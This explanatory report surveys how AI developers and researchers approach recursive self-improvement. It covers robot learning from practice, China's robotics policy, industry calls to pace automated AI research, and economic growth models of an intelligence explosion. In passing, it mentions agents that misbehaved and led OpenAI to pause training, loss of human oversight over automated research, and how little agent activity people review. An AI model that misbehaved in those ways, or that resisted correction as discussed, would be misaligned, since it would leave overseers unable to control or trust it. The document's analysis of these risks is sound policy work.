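Suppose the network predicts that folding a shirt will take another 60 seconds. Five seconds later it predicts 50, so the advantage is 60 − 5 − 50 = 5 seconds. If the robot instead crumples the shirt and the prediction rises to 80, the advantage is −25 seconds. Recap labels each movement as positive or negative, depending on whether its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task. It trains the model on both kinds, then prompts it to produce positive ones. The robot then practises again, a person reports which attempts succeeded, and the new attempts join the training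 data.

On some of the hardest tasks, Recap more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. Data from this practice then helped to train π0.7, which matched the specialised Recap models on laundry, espresso and box building. When Ai and colleagues left the earlier models' test attempts out of the training data, π0.7 did worse on all of these tasks. Data from earlier models therefore improved a later one, although people chose the tasks, judged the results and designed the training.

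### Folding shirts with an unfamiliar robot

In late October, π0.7 was still the newest model on Physical Intelligence's list of publications. Its most informative test used a pair of heavy industrial arms, though the company had laundry-folding data only from a smaller, lighter robot. As a baseline, the company asked ten of its most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of remote-control experience, to fold shirts with the industrial arms for the first time.

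| | Success rate | Average progress through the task |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 80.6% | 90.9% |
| π0.7 | 80.0% | 85.6% |

The operators and π0.7 succeeded equally often, but if a success counts as 100% progress, the operators' failed attempts got about halfway on average and the model's only a little over a quarter of the way. The operators would also presumably improve after a few shirts, whereas π0.7 would need more training. Still, the model gripped the cloth from directly above, which suits the larger arms better, instead of just copying movements from the smaller robot.

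It is harder to tell whether π0.7 can do new tasks. When Physical Intelligence asked it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it did only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step, and the company could then train a model to give those instructions instead. *π0.7* (2026) reports that a long search of the training data found two attempts in which a robot closed an air fryer, and some related public data. The task was therefore unfamiliar to the model, although it had been trained on some data involving air fryers.

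### Why a robot learns more slowly than a program

Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (March 2026) describes a robot that learned to plug in an Ethernet cable faster. The large model stayed fixed while a small network learned to adjust the robot's movements. The median attempt fell from 228 time steps to 66, compared with 146 for a person using remote control. The robot needed only 15 minutes of practice data, but collecting it took two hours because of equipment resets and other overhead.

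At two hours a run, one robot could complete 24 such experiments in two days. AutoResearch completed about 700 in the same time on a small language model. The experiments aren't equivalent, but a faster chip wouldn't remove the robot's delay, which has little to do with computing power.

Testing whether a change has helped also takes a long time. Suppose a change raises a robot's success rate from 80% to 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers need about 900 trials of each version. At three minutes a trial, those 1,800 trials take 90 hours on one robot. If the gain is half as large, they need roughly four times as many trials. As robots get better and the remaining gains get smaller, each round of improvement may take longer to verify.

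Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, compare other conditions that affect the two loops. The main differences are these:

| | Software | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a result | A program runs tests | Sensors, people or learned detectors judge it, and can miss things |
| Starting again | Often a fresh copy | A person or another routine may have to put everything back |
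| Undoing a mistake | A saved version often restores everything | The software returns, but damage may remain |
| Changes over time | Tools and tests change | Grippers also wear, and sensors lose their calibration |

Faulty checks can mislead a real robot just as they can SIMA 2, for example if a sensor registers a loose grasp as a firm one. More practice may also not help much. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work in which data from robots' own attempts often brought modest gains that levelled off, and sometimes made a robot perform worse.

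They also require more for recursion than better performance from one model to the next. A system has to use what it learned from earlier improvements to make its next improvement better, and the part that makes the improvements has to apply that knowledge to itself. None of the physical studies they reviewed had isolated this effect. Recap doesn't meet this test because it improves a robot but not itself.

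### Simulators and fleets

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Kyle Vedder, one of π0.7's many co-authors, thinks robot learning will develop as language models did. He expects developers to train robots on a large number of examples first and then by reinforcement learning in simulation, where robots don't wear out and a program can reset thousands of copies at once. He thinks the remaining research problem is to copy real situations into a conventional simulator and transfer what the robot learns back to the real world.

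His colleagues have put more weight on real-world practice, which they consider essential for reinforcement learning, according to a podcast summary from Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors. The two views are closer than they seem, because a simulator needs real measurements to reproduce a slippery cable or a crumpled shirt. A more accurate simulator reduces the number of real trials a developer needs.

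A fleet of robots could also shorten the wait. Thirty robots could run the 90 hours of trials in three hours, although the developer would still pay for 90 robot-hours. Collecting data from robots that already work for customers could be much cheaper, because the customers pay for the robots. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a method that pools such data from several robots.

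In October, Physical Intelligence and its competitor Generalist opened waiting lists for online access to their best models. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how customers use the service: they record demonstrations, train a model, test it, and use the failures to decide what to record next. Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* suggests that these customers' experience could reach the model developers and speed up the whole industry. But a fleet of robots that packs the same boxes every day soon produces little new information for training. The robots also still need people to intervene. One partner told Physical Intelligence that the company's newer model meant "less fatigue for our remote intervention team".

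### China's targets, money and training centres

China's government has made embodied intelligence an industrial priority. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's 2023 guidelines on humanoid robots called for mass production by 2025, two or three companies with global influence, and a secure supply chain by 2027. The government's annual work report first named embodied AI in March 2025, as one of several "industries of the future" that were to receive growing investment. That October, the Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan put it on a similar list with quantum technology, nuclear fusion and brain–computer interfaces.

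The best-known funding figure comes from a state venture fund that China's planning agency announced in March 2025. The fund was meant to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over 20 years, much of it from local governments and private investors. It covers many technologies, not just robotics.

Public bodies also help collect data. A centre in Shanghai with national and local backing opened a training site in January 2025 for more than 100 humanoid robots. If 100 robots worked eight hours a day, 250 days a year, they would log 200,000 hours annually. Even if only a quarter of those hours were usable, the site would produce 50,000 hours of data a year, comparable to the "tens of thousands of hours" of demonstrations behind π∗0.6. Whether the data are useful depends on how varied the tasks are and how well skills transfer between robots with different bodies.

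The policy has coincided with rapid growth in manufacturing. Unitree's G1, a cheap humanoid from 2024, made it much easier for researchers everywhere to work on such robots, according to Understanding Robots. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* reports that the company has since raised roughly $900 million on the stock market. But in November 2025 China's planning agency warned that the country had more than 150 humanoid robot makers and that too many were building similar products.

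### Chinese developers on models that improve themselves

The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 promotes software agents and AI for science as well as robots, and Chinese companies describe self-improvement in several ways. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that China has chosen robots while the United States has chosen recursive self-improvement.

MiniMax comes closest to Anthropic and OpenAI. When it released its M2.7 model in March 2026, it described the model as taking part in its own development. MiniMax said M2.7 could handle 30% to 50% of a reinforcement-learning team's workflow, with researchers stepping in for important decisions. In a separate experiment, the model spent more than 100 rounds changing the software that organises its programming work, and raised its score on internal tests by 30%. These are the company's own figures. As in the Darwin Gödel Machine,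 the experiment changed only the software around the model.

Alibaba puts self-improvement further in the future. In September 2025, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, described three stages toward superintelligence: AI learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. He thought the last stage would require AI to learn directly from the physical world, since text records only what people have already noticed. On this view, robots and other connected machines supply data that recursive self-improvement needs.

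DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model uses similar language for something more limited, the "self-evolution" of an early version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks. That version's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. The model learned from its own attempts, much as a robot does with Recap, but DeepSeek's researchers designed the training.

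These companies are also moving into robotics. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* summarises a Financial Times report that DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese language-model developer, are competing with Google DeepMind, the maker of Gemini Robotics, to build the "brain" for humanoid robots. *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) cites embodied models from Alibaba's Qwen team, Tencent and Xiaomi. Several Chinese developers are therefore pursuing both routes, as Google is, and some of their robot models build directly on their language models.

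### Robots that build chips and power stations

Robots could matter to recursive self-improvement even if general intelligence can be created without them. If they could build chip factories and power stations, the chip-production loop would no longer depend on how many trained builders a country has. Robots could also run laboratory experiments around the clock, including tests of new materials for chips.

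Robots could also build more robots. If a fleet of 1,000 doubled every year by building new robots, it would pass one million after ten years. But every new robot needs motors, metals and chips, and whichever supply grew most slowly would limit the fleet's growth.

There are small signs of this. Almond, an early customer of Physical Intelligence, makes a two-armed robot called Axol and wants it to build itself. After four days of work with Physical Intelligence's models, Axol could smooth the edges of spacers used in its own assembly. Another customer, Actor, uses an autonomous wheel loader to fill dump trucks in Utah, which is closer to the work of building a power station.

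Both jobs are a tiny part of what the argument requires. Modern chip factories already use machines to move silicon wafers between steps, so general-purpose robots would add little to the production line. They would help more with constructing the building and with installing and repairing equipment, where every site is different and a mistake can ruin an expensive machine. A robot that fails at one shirt in five isn't ready for this work. Physical Intelligence, which has good reason to be optimistic, says that robotic construction, surgery and warehouse automation each require "an entire company" to tackle.

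Construction Physics calls the abilities of today's robot AI "very limited" but suggests they could improve very quickly, as those of language models did. How quickly they improve depends partly on software. Luo and colleagues describe ENPIRE, a system in which coding agents use the results of robot experiments to rewrite the robots' training software. Better coding agents could therefore produce better robot models, which a developer could install on existing robots within hours. Manufacturing enough robots to speed up chip factory construction worldwide would take much longer.

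## Why the developers chose differently, and where they stand on slowing down

Robots, world models and self-improving language models can all help build one another, so a developer that starts with one is partly guessing which will pay off first. The main positions look like this:

| Developer | What it means by RSI | Main bet | Public evidence | Limit it describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The autonomous kind, in its June report | Claude does most of the work on the next Claude | Claude leads 26% of AI research; METR estimates a doubled pace | Two-week wait before a new model helps build later ones |
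| OpenAI | Both kinds | Automated researcher by March 2028 | Agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided | Halt at its Critical threshold until it has specified safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Both kinds | Gemini improves Gemini, alongside world models and robots | 1% off Gemini's training time; no significant overall acceleration | Safety case before release or high-risk internal use |
| xAI | Each model builds the next | Full automation by 2027 | Musk's statements | Automatic controls that Musk wants to build |
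| Microsoft | Mostly the autonomous kind, which it rejects | Specialised AI under human control | Seven in-house models, a draft code of conduct | Models may not expand their own goals or resist correction |
| AMI Labs | Not among its stated aims | World models that predict representations | Meta's V-JEPA 2 placed unfamiliar objects 65–80% of the time | Plans must respect safety guardrails |
| Physical Intelligence | Robots learn from practice, but people design the training | One model for many robots | Folded shirts with unfamiliar arms 80% of the time | People step in when robots fail |

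Even within Anthropic, the definition of recursive self-improvement varies. In its June report, the company reserved the term for full autonomy, but ETV Bharat quotes chief executive Dario Amodei defining it in September as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". By that definition, it has already begun, as Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger said months earlier, quoted in Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*.

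Nobody has publicly shown autonomous recursive self-improvement. In an October 2026 RAND paper, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. The developers therefore have little direct evidence to settle their disagreement about where AI-assisted improvement leads.

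### What 25 researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and spoke to 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Most researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough.

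People inside the companies said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another, but also that strong believers often leave academia to join the companies. Sceptics pointed out that the companies have reason to exaggerate because they want to impress investors. Academics have reason to be critical, since peer review rewards criticism, and one interviewee said that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion at a university risks looking like a crackpot.

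Field and colleagues' counts can't be generalized to the whole field, because the team recruited 15 participants through papers and workshops, many of them on self-improvement, and the other ten through referrals and professional contacts. The interviews also predate the period in which METR measured faster progress at Anthropic.

### Can AI learn judgement from tasks with answers?

Fifteen of the 25 interviewees distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two interviewees said the difficulty is telling good ideas from bad ones, because a model can already produce plenty of both. A doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while models tend to learn what is typical.

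Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, are more hopeful because AI research happens mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success. Agents can make a change, see the result, and learn which changes speed up their own progress. In biology, they might have to wait for slow, noisy or expensive experiments. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft helped write the paper, so senior people at companies with different policies accept much of the same analysis.

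Whether a research idea works eventually shows if the judgement behind it was right. But if a decision can be evaluated only in the finished model, AI may have to wait three months or more to learn from each one.

This question divides researchers such as Jeff Clune and Zitong Yang more clearly than it divides the companies. Anthropic doesn't need a full answer because it thinks people could keep choosing the directions, and LeCun's objection doesn't depend on the answer because it concerns the physical world.

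### Ideas, computing power or physical data

If good ideas are scarce, a company gains most by automating its researchers. If computing power is scarce, a shortage of chips will hold up the automated researchers' work, so better chips should come first. And if AI lacks data about the physical world, neither approach helps much without robots or world models.

Computing power came up as a limit in 11 of Field and colleagues' interviews, and data in five. Chan, Winter and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. The key question is whether useful experiments must get larger as the largest training runs do. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works at full scale, but researchers can already extrapolate from some very small ones.

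According to the paper's forecast, internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, models can replace some of that text with practice on tasks that can be checked automatically. Such practice is much less useful for learning how physical objects behave, such as how a cable bends.

The start-ups' choices fit this explanation well. Ricursive Intelligence works on chips, Physical Intelligence collects robot data, and Recursive Superintelligence wants AI that generates its own research questions. A start-up has to act as if it knew which input was scarce, but the larger companies hedge. Google works on all three, and OpenAI has invested in Physical Intelligence while building an automated researcher.

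### What the companies already have

A developer's existing business is a better guide to its approach. Anthropic and OpenAI sell coding agents and also use them for part of their research. Google can use AlphaEvolve to optimise its own chips and data centres. Microsoft can be patient because it gets early access to OpenAI's best models. Richard Socher, who co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, made the case for starting with code by telling Axios that "AI is code, and AI can code."

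Assets don't explain everyone's choice of approach. LeCun left Meta, which had plenty of computing power and language models, because he believed in a different one. People can choose employers who share their assumptions, which makes the companies look more certain than the field is.

Rivalry also matters. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on its video generator Sora, said that people at OpenAI had once considered AI that builds AI dangerous, according to Head Topics' *耳を疑った……元OpenAI”中の人“が暴露する「AI競争」の裏側*. He said it became the company's central goal as OpenAI followed Anthropic's lead and feared being overtaken. One former employee's account can't establish OpenAI's motives, but it would explain why two companies with different safety rules ended up with such similar plans.

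### Fear doesn't predict caution

Microsoft cites the risk of losing control as its reason for limiting autonomy, but the companies racing towards self-improvement have given public warnings that are at least as strong. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that careless RSI could leave people "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand". Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%, according to a summary of a Wall Street Journal article on the Greek site Reporter.gr.

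The companies seem to differ more about what their own restraint would achieve. A developer that expects a less careful rival to take its place can fear the technology and still think that stopping alone would make things worse. That reasoning suits a company that wants to continue, so it deserves close examination. It also leads naturally to asking for a slowdown that applies to everyone.

### The July letter and the September essay

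In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, divides their argument into three claims:

- Frontier AI companies are close to fully automating AI research.
- Automating it would pose serious risks.
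- Building the option to pace it is a good way to address those risks.

The third claim is about an option, and someone who thinks full automation is five years away could still sign, because governments would need time to agree on rules and learn how to check compliance. IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on risk guidelines and technical verification methods.

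Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", ETV Bharat reports. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists the three steps he proposed: independent evaluators embedded inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

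Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right", which is hard to reconcile with his plan to automate model development by 2027. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September. He holds that each company can judge its own risks, but this doesn't address the case Amodei worries about, in which a company sees the risk and continues because its rivals will.

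President Trump rejected new guardrails. On 29 September he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* reports that the accord is voluntary and that no court can enforce it. Jensen Huang's Nvidia, which sells chips to much of the industry, and Zuckerberg's Meta thus agreed on how companies supervise themselves, but signing did not mean agreeing to Amodei's slowdown.

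### The cost of slowing alone

Pistillo and colleagues explain why competition pushes companies to remove people from research. By Amdahl's law, each remaining human step costs more as AI takes over the steps around it. Suppose AI does its share of the work instantly:

| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 60% | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

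Raising the share of work handed to AI from 50% to 60% increases speed by a quarter. Raising it from 90% to 95% doubles the speed, although it hands over only half as much additional work. Keeping the last few decisions with people therefore slows the work the most, and those decisions include whether to start a training run or release a model. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's observation that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without the wait, a typical session could finish up to five times as fast.

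Keeping people in those steps has this drawback whether or not a company's rivals do the same. Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. With a big lead, it could pause for a while and still be ahead, but otherwise a pause might change who reaches dangerous capabilities first while barely delaying them.

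Waiting for a significant lead before pausing makes sense for one company but works badly as a rule for all of them. If several developers are close together and each waits for such a lead, none of them will pause.

Whether they can escape this depends on their preferences. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. If each would slow down once it was sure that the other had, they need only reliable information, which embedded evaluators could provide. If either would use the other's slowdown to pull ahead, they also need a penalty, probably set in law. Pistillo and colleagues quote an industry expectation that an early advantage could grow into "a durable lead in AI itself", and the more a company believes that, the more tempted it will be to cheat.

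Checking compliance would also be difficult. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could give only a wide range for the acceleration. An agreement to limit the pace of progress could easily fail because of that uncertainty. One of Field and colleagues' interviewees said red lines have a similar problem, because they match the risk less closely the more precisely a government defines them. Waiting periods are easier to check, because an evaluator can compare the date a company finished a model with the date its researchers started using it.

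### Accelerating while asking for a brake

In the same weeks that Amodei called for a slowdown, METR estimated that Anthropic had doubled its pace. The obvious criticism is that the company wants credit for caution while doing what it warns about.

Amodei can reply that he asked for a common limit, and that someone can support a higher tax without paying extra voluntarily. The comparison works if one company's restraint would achieve little. But it excuses only the failure to slow down alone, not every decision to go faster, and Anthropic describes faster research to investors as central to its business.

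A second defence is that safety work needs capable AI. Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that every frontier company relies on it to monitor agents, strengthen security and study how models work, so a ban on using AI to improve AI could make safety much harder. He supports embedded evaluators, audits and disclosure of incidents instead. This is a good argument against a complete ban, but a much weaker one for Anthropic's present speed, because the company estimates that safety work uses only a small share of its research computing power.

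A company's sincerity is better judged by what it gives up before it has to. Anthropic has delayed the start of its next large training run to January, and OpenAI paused some training and shelved a model after its agents misbehaved. Both companies gave something up, but OpenAI was responding to incidents, and its researchers used most of the freed computing power in August for other work. Leading companies also have a selfish reason to want a shared limit, because it could protect their lead.

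### What they have done since

Anthropic has gone furthest on the first of Amodei's steps by giving six METR researchers employee-level access in October. Such access lets an evaluator look at almost anything, but there is too much for anyone to review it all. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's figures that people at the company review about 0.0001% of agent activity or less.

The two-week wait, announced on 30 November, is the clearest limit on speed so far. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) lists a mandatory lag of this kind among existing proposals. If a company finished a new frontier model every four months, two weeks would be about a ninth of each cycle. The wait would delay research by less than two weeks, because researchers could keep using the previous model during the wait.

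Coordination between companies has moved more slowly. In November, Pistillo and colleagues found that companies still reported on automated research voluntarily, sporadically and using their own measures. Pistillo's group wants a US government centre for AI standards to set a minimum standard for these reports. Chan, Winter and colleagues recommend that policymakers consider requiring companies to report to governments and outside auditors. Almost all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favoured some form of transparency.

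A government can't tell from reports alone when to act. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that one prominent set of proposed measures doesn't clearly define when automation becomes excessive. Without a clear threshold, two governments could read the same figures and disagree about whether to slow down.

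## How fast a self-improvement loop could raise capabilities

A self-improvement loop speeds up if AI gets better at research faster than the remaining problems get harder, and slows down if it doesn't. Economists already have a model for this, because the same question comes up in research on crops and computer chips.

### A growth model for AI research

Let *A* be the level of a developer's software. When *A* doubles, the developer needs half as much training compute to reach the same capability. Let *R* be the research input, meaning all the labour and equipment that go into finding improvements. Then

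growth rate of *A* = constant × *R*^λ ÷ *A*^β

The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps. If λ is 1, doubling the research input doubles the pace of progress. λ may well be lower, because people working on the same problem at the same time often find the same things. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate that a given research input produces.

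When people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire them and buy equipment. The loop closes if AI supplies the research instead. A company whose software is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Each doubling of *A* then multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there is more research, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas are harder to find. Progress speeds up if *r* = λ ÷ β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. (The *r* used earlier for AlphaEvolve's savings was a different ratio.)

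Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before:

| *r* | The tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 21 months | 121 months |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. At *r* = 1.2 the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that *A* becomes infinite after 46 months, which can't happen. In practice *r* would eventually fall, as the easy improvements ran out or the hardware reached its limits.

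The starting speed matters as much as *r*. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that once AI could do all AI research, software would improve at 2 to 32 times the pace of 2020–2024, with a median of 8. If software efficiency normally triples each year, it doubles every seven and a half months, and at eight times that pace it would double in less than a month. Even at *r* = 0.8, where the loop gradually slows down, ten doublings would then take only about 19 months, compared with more than six years at the normal pace.

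### Estimating *r* from past progress

When software grows at a steady rate, the extra research must be just cancelling out the growing difficulty, so *r* equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts software growth at threefold a year. It assumes that research input has also tripled each year, based on estimates for staff and experiment compute, which gives an *r* of about 1.

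Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. It concludes that progress would accelerate if AI automated the research, and that AI could become dramatically more capable within months on fixed hardware. But it measures research effort by the number of human researchers. If experiment compute grew faster than staff, some of the improvement came from the added compute, and *r* is lower than the paper estimates.

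The estimates of software growth also vary enormously. Cunningham and colleagues list several, and each implies a different *r*:

| Estimated yearly growth in software efficiency | *r* if research input triples each year | *r* if it doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (first stage of training, small models) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2.5 times (first stage of training, frontier models) | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 times (first stage of training) | 1.0 | 1.6 |
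| 10 times (all stages) | 2.1 | 3.3 |

This range is far too wide to show whether a loop would accelerate, since the difference between 0.8 and 1.2 changes the answer by years.

The estimates vary partly because nobody observes software efficiency directly. Researchers usually take the total gain in capability, subtract the part explained by extra training compute, and attribute the rest to software. Companies have revealed little about their training compute since 2024, so the amount to subtract is uncertain.

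If many improvements work well only on very large models, as the first two rows of the table suggest, then some of what looks like software progress depends on building larger models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which better algorithms add nothing until training compute catches up. In that case, a loop on fixed hardware would stall even if the historical figures gave an *r* well above 1.

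*r* can also change over time. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research input has jumped and software progress hasn't sped up to match, *r* is now lower than the historical figures suggest. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports a similar argument from the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* mentions sceptics who point out that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing faster than its models' capabilities.

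Progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find, if AI adds research input faster than the difficulty rises. Ideas get harder to find in every row of the first table, including the one where progress speeds up.

Better data may become available. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in late November OpenAI published how the perplexity of its models after pre-training had improved over time, and proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing AI development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If companies also published the compute used for each model, outsiders could estimate software growth much more accurately.

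### Can more labour replace more chips?

So far *R* has been a single quantity, but research needs both labour and experiment compute. A loop on fixed hardware supplies only more labour, and whether that is enough depends on how well one can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula from economics:

*R* = (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

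*K* is research compute, *L* is labour (human or AI), and γ is the weight on compute. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which is high if labour can easily replace compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1 − γ). Suppose the weights are equal, compute stays fixed, and AI multiplies labour by 100:

| σ | Increase in research input |
|---|---|
| 2 (labour replaces compute easily) | 30 times |
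| 1 | 10 times |
| 0.5 (each badly needs the other) | just under 2 times |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 0.5, even multiplying labour by a million would not quite double research input, because nearly all of the automated researchers would be waiting for chips.

AI researchers tend to expect a speed-up of this kind. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewees estimated how much sooner ten years of progress would arrive if cognitive labour became abundant. Most named the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint, and one said there was already a backlog.

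Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how companies' use of labour and compute changes with their relative prices, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. If experiments have to get bigger as frontier models do, a company with ten times as many chips may not be able to increase the number of useful experiments it runs. Prices are also a poor guide when a company can't hire as many good researchers as it wants at the going wage.

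Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, treats the compute bottleneck as one of the strongest objections to an explosion on fixed hardware. Past spending gives some reason to doubt the most severe version of this objection. If σ were very low, the scarcer input would set the pace, so as chips became cheaper and more plentiful, companies would have run short of researchers and spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute. Yet by one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, researchers' salaries are only about a third of the cost of training models.

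Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. OpenAI's November survey asked something similar, and the median answers were that a team would give up 40% of its staff or 30% of its compute to keep its coding agents. If those two losses hurt equally and σ is 1, labour has a weight of about 41% and compute 59%. Answers to two hypothetical questions are weak evidence, but they suggest that both inputs matter.

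### Cotra's calculation

METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast concerns overall capability. It doesn't give the increase in researchers' output that lies behind it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked this out the day after METR published. She is on METR's staff but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. With round numbers, her reasoning goes like this:

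1. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so their growth rates add up. Suppose each normally supplies half of the progress: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.
2. To double the total while training compute grows as before, software has to supply 1.5. That is three times its old pace.
3. Software improvements take labour and experiment compute. If both have equal weight and σ is 1, research input is the square root of labour times compute. If experiment compute also grows as before, tripling research input takes nine times the labour.

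Cotra gives ranges of 2 to 3 times for software and 4 to 9 times for labour, then raises the labour figure to about 10 because several months of faster progress have used up easy ideas sooner. She compares this to every researcher at Anthropic living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, since a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much done as one person.

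Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter:

| Assumption changed | Software pace needed | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 times | 9 times |
| AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, not 2 | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| AI makes it 1.4 times as fast | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| Software normally supplies 42% of progress | 3.4 times | 11 times |
| Software normally supplies 60% | 2.7 times | 7 times |
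| Labour has a weight of 41% | 3 times | 14 times |
| AI also doubles the experiments each chip can run | 3 times | 4.5 times |
| σ is 0.5 | 3 times | No amount is enough |

According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect, training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year, and software has improved by a factor of three or ten, depending on the estimate. Software therefore accounts for 42% or 60% of the combined growth on a log scale, which makes Cotra's assumption of a half reasonable.

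The last row matters most because, if AI alone has made software progress three times as fast, experiment compute can't be a severe bottleneck unless AI has also found ways to run many more experiments on each chip. A sceptic can argue instead that, since a severe bottleneck is plausible, METR's figure is probably too high or AI caused less of the speedup than METR thinks. Anthropic redacted the evidence that might settle the question.

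Cotra's allowance for harder ideas may also be too small. Suppose λ and β both equal 1 in the growth model, and software normally triples each year. After half a year at triple speed, software is three times as advanced as it would have been, and further progress is three times as hard. Maintaining triple speed then takes nine times the usual research input, or 81 times the labour under Cotra's assumptions. Nobody at Anthropic claims anything close to that. So either software progress reached triple speed only recently, or ideas get harder more slowly than this, or the true acceleration is less than threefold.

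Cotra notes that her tenfold figure is close to the average of 12 in Anthropic's staff polls, but METR considers those polls very weak evidence. OpenAI's survey allows another check. If agents make each person at OpenAI about 1.7 times as productive and labour has a weight of 41%, research input rises by 23% and overall progress by about 12%. OpenAI's models have gained points about 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate for the frontier. The closeness of the 12% and 17% figures could be a coincidence, but at least the method doesn't predict a dramatic acceleration at a company that hasn't reported one.

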